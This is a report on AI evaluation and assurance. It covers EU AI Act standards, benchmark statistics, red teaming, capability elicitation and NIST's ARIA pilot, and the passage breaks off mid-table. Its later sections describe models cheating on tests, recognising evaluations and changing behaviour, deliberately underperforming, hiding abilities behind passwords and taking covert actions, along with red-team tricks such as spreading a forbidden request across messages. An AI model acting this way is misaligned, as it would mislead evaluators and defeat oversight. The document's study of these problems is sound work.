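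### The European standards are late

Standards matter more in Europe because providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement. A system that decides who gets a loan would generally be high-risk, while the bank's fee assistant probably would not.

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards. They were due by August 2025, but in April Euronews (2025) reported that they would not be ready until 2026. Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards and to the limited resources for writing them. The committee is also unusually large and diverse, which slows consensus, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in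 existing international work.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to try to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard for the EU AI Act to be published, in July 2026, and is now in use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law before listing it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted the text.

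EN 18286 covers how a provider governs and documents its work under Article 17 of the Act. It is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, and other standards are to cover matters such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC, which publishes EN 18286, exaggerates when it says in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything".

The other standards are behind schedule. The committee finished a draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation. But DIN, the German standards institute, was still collecting public comments on it until 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), so publication this year looks unlikely. The draft on logging, the records a system keeps of its own operation, went out for comment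 in May 2026, 15 months after the due date given in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish its cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, in January 2027.

The delay has affected the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, cites the late standards in its recitals. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

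The way the standards are made has also drawn complaints. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards come close to having the force of law, though standards organisations write them and sell copies. The German standards institute charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft.

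Companies that already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate had hoped to reuse it. But according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the final Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the harmonised standards. One difficulty is that standards differ in whose risk they address. A bank's ordinary risk management might focus on fines and lost business, whereas the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights. The draft European standard on risk management explicitly excludes risks that organisations themselves face.

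Even that draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's description of its scope, though it requires providers to establish objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. NTIA had expected that standards bodies would not set such levels.

### What a process certificate leaves out

Two banks with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could therefore have very different assistants. Suppose one bank tolerates a 1% error rate on fees and the other 10%, and both test on schedule, keep good records and act when the error rate exceeds their limit. An auditor could find both management systems in order, and a customer comparing the certificates would see no difference between the assistants.

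MLCommons, an industry association that builds benchmarks, considers ISO/IEC 42001 essential for governance but objects that it does not specify measurements to show that a model's risks are within acceptable limits. MLCommons raised this while announcing its own testing programme, so it had something to gain from pointing out the gap. But the gap is real, and the European risk management draft has it too.

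Process certificates can still be useful. A test result applies to one version of a system on one set of questions, and the bank may change the assistant the next day. A certifier can check whether such a change triggers a new test and whether anyone reads customers' complaints, which a benchmark score can't show. The certificate is therefore some evidence of whether the bank will notice its assistant getting worse, but very little evidence of how good the assistant is now. ISO/IEC 42001 is also only three years old, so there isn't yet much evidence on whether certified companies' systems fail less often.

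### Two attempts to add test results

In February 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, with backers including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Under the plan, developers would use a benchmarking service before release, first for practice and then for an official result. MLCommons would condense the results into a risk label that non-specialists could understand. It would also help people build versions of the benchmarks for other languages, regions and industries.

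The announcement described plans more than finished products. MLCommons wants to keep the service's benchmarks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are good. MLCommons sells the service, and its backers also have interests. Google and Microsoft make models that could carry the label, and the accounting firm KPMG advises companies on AI.

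A label would help the bank choose a model, and MLCommons suggests companies use it when they assess suppliers. But the label would tell the bank little about the finished assistant, because a general test of a model can't include the bank's price list or its tool for freezing cards.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. AIUC, the company behind it, also arranges insurance for agents. In 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, to pair AIUC-1 certification with SOC 2 examinations, according to *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026). In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, with new tests every quarter.

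For the bank, that could mean an accountant examining who may change the assistant's instructions while testers try to trick the assistant into freezing a stranger's card. The combination covers both process and behaviour, which neither part does alone. AIUC sells the certification, and accounting firms sell the SOC 2 examinations. Desai calls the pairing a promising step, though she heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance. She also warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for approval of the whole system. A buyer would need to check which tools and kinds of attack the tests covered.

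### Which kind of standard ages faster

The best argument for process standards is that they stay useful longer than test thresholds. A benchmark loses its value once nearly every good model scores close to the maximum, and new capabilities bring risks that old tests miss. MLCommons expects to keep revising its benchmarks, and AIUC-1's quarterly retests are also based on the assumption that results go out of date. International standards take so long to write that any score set in one could be obsolete by the time it is published.

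In AI 600-1, published in 2024, NIST cited research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. That finding was about the models of the time and isn't reliable evidence about today's. The document's advice that developers plan tests for dangerous capabilities before building a highly capable model is as useful now as it was then.

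Process standards, too, can become outdated quickly, for reasons unrelated to technology. Five months after ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the AI Office found that it did not fully fit the Act, and NIST is revising its framework partly because a new administration objected to some of its contents.

Thresholds also go out of date at different rates. One that depends on what the best models can do may last only months. The bank's 1% limit depends on how many wrong answers its customers should have to put up with, so a better model doesn't make a 2% error rate more acceptable. The bank can keep that limit even when a new price list means it has to change the questions.

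A process standard could require each company to publish its error limits, the tests behind them and the date of the latest results, without setting the limits itself. Customers could then see if one certified bank tolerates ten times as many errors as another, and either bank could tighten its limit without waiting for a standards committee.

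## Benchmarks: how a score is produced and what it supports

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark evaluation, software gives the items to a model and scores its answers, sometimes using a second model as the judge. Organisations that lack the time or expertise for other tests can still run a benchmark, so benchmark scores often influence which AI systems they buy.

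On 30 January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. The guide is mainly for the technical staff who run the tests, according to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice*, a companion guide that builds on the draft. The network's ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya. It finished the guide around the time of a meeting in Seoul, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

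Suppose the bank is choosing which model to rent for its assistant. It finds a public benchmark of 200 questions about everyday banking, each with five possible answers. To get a useful score, the bank must state its objective, choose the benchmark, fix the settings, run the test, mark the answers, analyse the results and report them. A mistake at any step can make the score nearly meaningless, even if it is precise.

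### Choosing what to measure

"Which model is best?" is too vague an objective, because the best model for summarising contracts may be poor at explaining an overdraft. The network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they run any tests. To choose between two models, the bank needs questions hard enough that the models score differently. To find out whether either is good enough, it needs questions like those its customers ask, even if both models get nearly all of them right. If the bank doesn't write down its objective first, it may look at the results and decide that the test measured whatever its favourite model did well.

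An objective can also leave out something important. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different homes. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other organisations told NIST that the highest-stakes decisions come at this stage, because a well-run test can still miss the harms that matter most. The bank's 200 questions, for instance, would not reveal whether the assistant is less helpful to customers with foreign-sounding names. To find out, the bank would have to ask the same questions under different names and compare the replies.

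Construct validity is how well a test measures what the tester wants to measure. The bank wants to know if a model can answer customers' questions, which don't come with five answers to pick from. A model might recognise the right fee in a list and still fail to find it in a 12-page price document. The network recommends reading test items by hand, checking that their format suits the intended use, and measuring each skill separately. Here the skills would include understanding the customer, finding the fee and doing the arithmetic.

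Automation makes this harder because it favours tasks that software can mark. Software can easily check whether a model chose option B, but not whether a reply would calm someone who has just lost a card. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, a news report on AI 800-2, Kristen Smith (2026) summarises NIST's view that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that don't change over time. They work less well where quality is subjective or a person takes part in the task.

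Contamination happens when a model has learned from the test itself. The bank's 200 questions are public, so the developer may have trained its model on them, perhaps unintentionally, by collecting the web page they were on. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Training on questions in the same format can also raise a score, even if the test questions are new to the model. The bank hasn't seen the training data, so it can't rule out contamination, but it can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does noticeably worse on them.

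A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 96% and 98%, their ranking may depend on luck or on a few mistakes in the answer key. The bank could still use a saturated benchmark to screen out weak models, such as one that scored 70%.

### Questions the developer has never seen

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that partly addresses contamination by testing models on data their developers can't see. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, one organisation submits a private dataset and a task, and another submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data and publishes the result.

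The first three tasks in NIST's AI model evaluation programme concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text. NIST (2026) plans to launch with results from a single model, then expand in four phases, eventually reaching hundreds of tasks and datasets. The leaderboard will show each score's uncertainty.

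So far, none of this helps the bank choose a model for its assistant. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data. The bank could offer its own questions and have NIST test leading models on them, but in the early phases NIST will select datasets partly by how easy they are to add and how much impact it expects, so it may not prioritize questions about overdraft fees. As with MLCommons's private benchmarks, outsiders can't check the questions, though NIST at least doesn't sell models or ratings.

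### Settings, runs and marking

The settings include the wording of the instructions, how long the model may reason before it answers, whether it can use the internet, and whether the developer's safeguards are on. More reasoning generally raises both scores and costs. The network advises marking every model's answers the same way, but it allows different instructions for different models when the aim is to find each one's best performance. The bank wants to know what its customers will get. If it tests at the highest reasoning setting and then uses the cheapest one in its app, the score won't be for the product its customers use.

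Evaluators often adjust the instructions to get better answers. According to the network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to do this with the same questions that produce the final score. The score then comes out too high because the instructions have been fitted to those questions. The network suggests looking closely at two to five questions first, using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments, and keeping the other 20–30% untouched for the final test. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark would need a smaller share for adjustments.

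The test can also go wrong while it is running. A hosting company may serve a compressed version of the model that performs worse than the original. The bank could catch this by trying a few questions first and comparing the results with published scores. Models can cheat, for example by looking up the answers online or using a solution file left in the test environment. Some behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and they may not mention that they noticed. Evaluators need to keep and read the full record of questions and replies because these problems don't show up in a summary score.

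A script that marks a multiple-choice test by accepting only the letter B may reject "B, because the card is foreign". Open-ended answers usually need a human or a judge model to mark them, and the network advises checking a judge model's marks against human marks on a representative sample. NFHA found that its automated scoring had missed invented content and faulty prompts that staff caught by hand. It also warns that a developer may retire the judge model. The bank might then mark next year's assistant with a different judge and mistake the change of judge for a change in quality.

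Errors in the answer key can also distort results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with some grading errors. When a model was confident and correct but the key was wrong, the model looked overconfident. After the Princeton researchers restricted the test to verified tasks, nearly every model seemed better at predicting its own success.

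### Two meanings of 84%

Suppose the bank asks each of the 200 questions five times and gets 1,000 answers. The model gets 160 questions right every time and the other 40 right one time in five. Its score is (160 + 40 × 0.2) / 200, or 84%. With five options per question, guessing would also be right one time in five, so the model's correct answers to those 40 may be due to chance.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-3, shows that the certainty of the 84% depends on what the bank wants to know. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. The best estimate of both is 84% here, but the estimate of generalised accuracy is much less certain.

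The only uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from differences between runs. The 160 questions that the model always gets right add none. Each of the other 40 has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on a single run, or 0.032 for the average of five runs. The variance of the whole score is 40 × 0.032 / 200² = 0.000032. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. If the bank repeated the test with the same questions, the score would probably fall between 83% and 85%.

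For generalised accuracy, the bank must also account for how a different set of 200 questions might have been easier or harder. The bank's questions fall into two groups: 80% average a score of 100%, which is 16 points above the overall mean, and the other 20% average a score of 20%, which is 64 points below it. The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 16² + 0.2 × 64²) = 32 points. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 95% range of roughly 80% to 88%.

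Treating the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 separate questions would give a standard error of 1.2 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Asking each question 50 times would cut the first standard error from 0.6 to about 0.2 points but leave the second above 2. The bank would need about 800 questions to halve the second. If it used 150 of its questions to adjust the instructions and kept only 50 for the final test, the second standard error would rise to about 4.5 points.

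This matters when the bank compares models. If a rival model with a similar pattern of errors scored 87%, the bank could be fairly sure that the rival was better on these 200 questions, but much less sure that it would be better on other questions of the same kind. Comparing the two models question by question might narrow that uncertainty.

Even generalised accuracy applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If real customers write vaguer messages, ask two things at once or misspell their account name, the 80% to 88% range doesn't apply.

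### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues recommend generalised linear mixed models, which other fields have long used but AI evaluators seldom do. These estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. Let yᵢⱼₖ be 1 if AI model j answers question i correctly on run k, and 0 if it doesn't. A simple version is:

yᵢⱼₖ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

log[pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)] = θⱼ − bᵢ

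bᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

In the first line, pᵢⱼ is the probability that the AI model answers the question correctly on each run. The second line makes that probability depend on the gap between the AI model's ability, θⱼ, and the question's difficulty, bᵢ. An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (0) and a 27% chance of correctly answering one with a difficulty of 3. The third line treats the questions as a sample from a larger population whose difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is its average over the whole population.

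Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different uncertainty ranges. For generalised accuracy, the mixed model gave the narrowest ranges and the usual method, a simple average, gave the widest. For benchmark accuracy, the usual method gave ranges much wider than necessary because it included uncertainty about which questions were chosen, even though the questions were fixed.

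Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond had particularly high difficulty estimates for these models. But the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels were inaccurate. Choosing questions labeled "hard" would therefore not necessarily produce a hard test for a model.

A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", models answer word problems about simple tables, and in "Formal Fallacies", they judge whether arguments are valid. The average doesn't show that the models' results varied in different ways on the two tasks. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on another. Their performance varied more from one question to the next on the table task.

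Mixed models gain precision by making extra assumptions, which would fit the bank's results poorly. If the questions' difficulties followed a bell curve, the model should get some questions right two, three or four times out of five, but the bank's results include no such questions. Evaluators can check for a poor fit like this, and finding one here should lead them to read the 40 difficult questions. Those questions might all be about foreign cards, or the answer key might be wrong for all of them.

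### Right once, or right every time

A bank cares whether its assistant is right every time. We can compare the model above (Model A) with a second model (Model B) that answers each of the 200 questions correctly 84% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 84% | 84% |
| Right at least once in four tries | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| Right on all four tries | 80% | 50% |
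| Standard error, these questions | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard error, questions like these | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |

Model B looks better if one success is enough, for instance when software can check several attempts and keep the one that works. For customers, who usually ask once and believe the reply, Model A is easier to manage because the bank can find out which questions it fails and send those to staff, whereas Model B might fail on any question.

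Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details, such as names or layout, but need the same skill. The researchers, who work at Google, asked 18 models every question six times.

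If a model answers a question correctly in c of n runs, pass@k is the chance that k runs drawn from those n include at least one right answer, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. The formulas are pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right answers in six runs, pass@4 is 100% but pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure multiplies pass^4 across the four questions in a family, which gives the chance that all 16 drawn answers are right. One wrong answer among the family's 24 runs lowers its score from 100% to 33%.

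The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the strictest measure they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

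Under the strict measure, a model that answered each question correctly 97% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, would pass only about 61% of families. The top models did better than that, so their mistakes must cluster in particular families, as Model A's do. People might not do well on this measure either. Individual human testers were right 91% of the time on the original questions in the final set, but each answered a question only once, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%.

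Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong, so their results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the results are better evidence that new models still have some of the old weaknesses.

Even simple questions proved hard to write. The researchers started with 315 question families, dropped 64 because too many people got the original question wrong, and then dropped another 115 for problems such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key. They used a judge model to mark replies and a different company's model to review the ones marked wrong. The second model flagged only 3% of these as possibly right, but this check could not find wrong answers that the judge had accepted. To limit contamination, the researchers published about a fifth of the questions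 and kept the rest private.

The Princeton University researchers had already asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They call a system reliable if it behaves consistently, keeps working despite rewording and small faults, and predicts when it is likely to fail. They treat the severity of failures separately. The most common violations on τ-bench were financial, such as wrong charges or refunds, which should concern the bank.

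The Princeton group calls its findings preliminary, and it recommends its own framework to NIST. Kelly and colleagues used newer models and different tasks and also found that accuracy concealed inconsistency, which supports the main point. The Princeton group adds that 90% accuracy may be enough when a person checks the output but too low when the system acts alone. By that reasoning, the bank should require more consistency from the tool that freezes cards than from a tool that drafts replies for staff.

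### What to report, and what the guides leave out

The NIST draft advises evaluators to make qualified claims and to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals. The bank could fairly report that a named version of the model, at stated settings, chose the right answer 84% of the time over five runs of 200 questions, and would probably score between 80% and 88% on similar ones. That evidence doesn't support the claim "The model gets 84% of banking questions right", and it supports "Our assistant is 84% accurate" even less, because nobody has tested the assistant.

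The network's guide covers only how to run existing automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It doesn't cover building new tests, red teaming, agents, expert assessment of professional work, how models tend to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, or the new field of open-world evaluations. The network considers many of the guide's practices relevant to agents, such as an assistant that can freeze cards, but refers readers elsewhere for the rest.

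The network also leaves out how to interpret results, so the bank would get no help deciding whether 84% is good enough. It also considers it an open question which steps evaluators with little money should put first, which is a practical problem because the guide is for third-party evaluators, who are often short of money.

The civil-society groups that commented on the NIST draft want stricter practices where AI affects housing, lending, jobs or health, including results for each legally protected group, human review, and monitoring after release. In places they urge NIST to "require" these practices, which voluntary guidance can't do. They also ask for advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. NIST could add that advice without new powers, and it would help evaluators who get a bad result shortly before a release.

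When CAISI released the draft, it said it did not plan to publish the comments. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have issued a final version or a response. The centre has since moved on to another method in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft open for comment until 22 February. The Princeton and civil-society comments are public only because their authors released them, so when a final AI 800-2 appears, outsiders will be able to check it against only some of the advice NIST received.

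## Red teaming, capability tests and trials with users

A benchmark puts the same questions to every model, and nobody tries to trick the model. But a few of the bank's customers will be thieves, and many others will ask for things that no question writer thought of. Evaluators have other tests for these situations. In red teaming, people or programs attack a system to make it misbehave. A dangerous-capability test measures how much harm a model could do, or help someone do, if a skilled person got the most out of it. In a field trial, ordinary people use the system for everyday tasks and then describe how it went.

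| Test | Inputs | Procedure | Output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A working system and a list of things it must not do | Testers try to make it do them | Failures, with the attacks that caused them | A clean result may only mean that testers lacked time, skill or access |
| Dangerous-capability test | A model, often with fewer safeguards, plus tools and hard tasks | Testers help the model do as well as it can | The tasks it completed, and how often | With too little help, the model looks weaker than it is |
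| Field trial | A working system and people like its future users | People use it, answer questions about it, and experts read the conversations | Ratings, and problems nobody predicted | Groups are small, and users may not notice errors |

### Red teaming

Suppose the bank hires a red team before releasing its assistant. The bank gives the testers three goals: see another customer's balance, freeze a stranger's card, and get the assistant to recommend buying shares. One tester might pose as a customer's worried son. Another might spread a forbidden request over several innocent-looking messages.

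The choice of testers matters because people tend to find the failures they already know about. A former fraud investigator knows how thieves talk to bank staff, and a Polish speaker may discover that the filter on investment advice works only in English. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 outside testers who attacked GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Programs can also attack a system, trying thousands of wordings overnight, but someone has to define what counts as success.

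Testers' access also affects what they can find. Giving them only the phone app realistically puts them in a thief's position, but they may spend days working out what any bank employee could tell them. If the bank shows them the assistant's instructions and its list of tools, they can spend that time on attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers several versions of the model, from different stages of training and with different safeguards. Comparing versions can show which problems later work removed, though a failure in an early version may not exist in the released one.

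Red teams also have limited time, so they can miss rare failures as easily as the fee tests can. A team would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works once in 1,000 tries. Criminals who share tips online can make far more attempts than a hired team, so a week of testing without a successful attack is weak evidence that none exists.

Someone has to grade the attacks that work. In a NIST pilot, red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort this took on a scale of one to five, and how obvious the failures were. The bank would also want to grade the harm. It is a nuisance if every third try gets the assistant to recommend shares, but an attack that freezes a stranger's card could leave someone abroad without money, even if it works only once in 500 tries. If the report only counts successful attacks, the share recommendations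 will look like the bigger problem.

NIST's pilot also counted it as a failure when a system withheld information it was allowed to give. This rule is sensible because the bank's assistant could otherwise get a perfect result by refusing to discuss cards at all.

Red-teaming exercises differ in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise linked to NIST. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to break the systems, but the results stayed unpublished. OpenAI's exercise for GPT-4o had more than twice as many testers and lasted months. OpenAI did not publish a count of its findings, but even if it had, a higher number could mean a weaker model, better testers, more time,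 or that each variation of an attack was counted separately.

Two teams that attack the same version of a system can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in the bank's assistant, another finds 10, and four flaws are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 30, of which the two teams have found 18. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, the easy ones tend to end up on both lists, so the true number is probably higher than 30.

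### What a model can do and what it usually does

The bank mostly cares about what its assistant does by default, with its normal instructions and safeguards on. Someone worried about attacks on hospitals needs to know what the underlying model can do. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still have the skills for it, and an attacker may find a way round the refusal.

To measure capability, testers try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They may switch off safeguards, improve the instructions, supply specialist software, allow more time and more attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. They then record which tasks the model completes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed leading developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One element the policies share is an intention to test models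 in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities.

A little extra effort can change a test's result a lot. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The model will complete the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If better tools raise its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. A tester who makes ten attempts without those tools has about a one in three chance of seeing no success. That tester might report that the model can't do the task, when a criminal with better tools could get it to succeed most of the time.

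Better instructions don't always bring out a model's full abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Testers without the password could often recover the hidden abilities fully by training the model on a few good examples. This is encouraging for developers, who can train their own models, but outside testers who can only send messages to a model can't use this method. The researchers also deliberately hid the abilities, so the result may not hold for every way a model could underperform.

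A model's success in a capability test is easier to interpret than a failure. In September 2026, OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its own framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can discover new security flaws in many strongly defended systems and develop attacks that use them, with little human direction, if it has "the right tools and access". This describes what Astra can do under favourable conditions and doesn't imply that it does so during ordinary tasks, such as fixing a customer's spreadsheet.

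When a model fails to complete the tasks in a capability test, the result applies only to the tools, time and methods that the testers used. Their report should therefore describe these. People may find better methods after the release, so a model that failed the tasks in January could complete them in June without any change to the model.

An accurate measurement of a model's capability doesn't show how much the model helps a person. Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's November draft, measure this more directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. If both groups do equally well because the instructions are already in a library, the model has the capability but adds little danger. These studies cost more than testing the model alone because they need enough volunteers to distinguish a real difference from chance.

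### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect when they are being tested. This has made it less safe to assume, as testers usually do, that a model will behave the same way when customers use it.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on transcripts of a chat.

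The study asked models to spot tests, so it did not show whether they notice tests without a prompt or change their behaviour when they do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that they change their behaviour. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information from a user. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and there was causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common and that its absence made them more common.

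In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large group of experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. The network of government AI institutes gave evaluators a similar warning in its July guide.

For example, suppose a model misleads users in 5% of conversations it takes to be real and in 0.5% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 1.4% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%), when the rate in real use is 5%. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 5%.

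A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test if it recognises the test, which makes a low score harder to trust. A high score is still good evidence of ability, provided the model didn't find the answer somewhere, because it can't fake a correct solution to a hard problem.

Evaluators can make tests more like real use. OpenAI now runs a new model through replayed records of its employees' programming work to measure how the model tends to behave. The bank's fee test has the same advantage because it was built from real customer messages. Evaluators can also read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed a test, though these signs don't always appear. Checking conversations after release avoids part of the problem because the conversations are real, but any harm they reveal has already happened.

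Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection worked and the models treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise (Xinhua, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models*, 2026). A model that behaves recklessly only in simulations is therefore still dangerous if it can mistake real systems for simulated ones.

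### NIST's pilot: three tests of the same applications

NIST combined several methods in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the programme's pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each had to do at least one of three jobs: discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around someone's diet, or plan a trip.

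These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones, which let volunteers attack the applications safely. A plot twist represented information a system should protect, such as personal data or dangerous instructions. The meal planner represented the risks of personalisation, and the travel planner represented systems that confidently state false information. But the results may not transfer to the more serious tasks, because a model's developer may have worked much harder to protect dangerous instructions than the ending of a sitcom.

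NIST tested the applications at three levels.

- **Model testing.** A tester sent a fixed script. For the meal planner, it began with a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then added a vegetarian, a $50 budget, eight guests, a nut allergy and a guest with coeliac disease.
- **Red teaming.** People tried to break the rules, for instance by getting a recipe that contained a forbidden ingredient or a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu.
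- **Field testing.** People planned their own meals or trips, or asked about a series they wanted to watch. They chatted for as long as they liked and then rated the application on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy.

An official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says the human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance. A fixed script can't do this because its questions are chosen before testing begins.

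Experts also read the conversations and answered questions about them. NIST then converted the experts' and testers' answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and combined them in a "measurement tree". *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to three of the applications, using feedback from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert reviews of 196 sessions.

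The calculation starts with individual questions and works upwards. In red teaming, for example, the experts' average for the travel planner was 3.52 and the testers' average was 2.24, so its red teaming score was the mean of the two, 2.88. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

| Level | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
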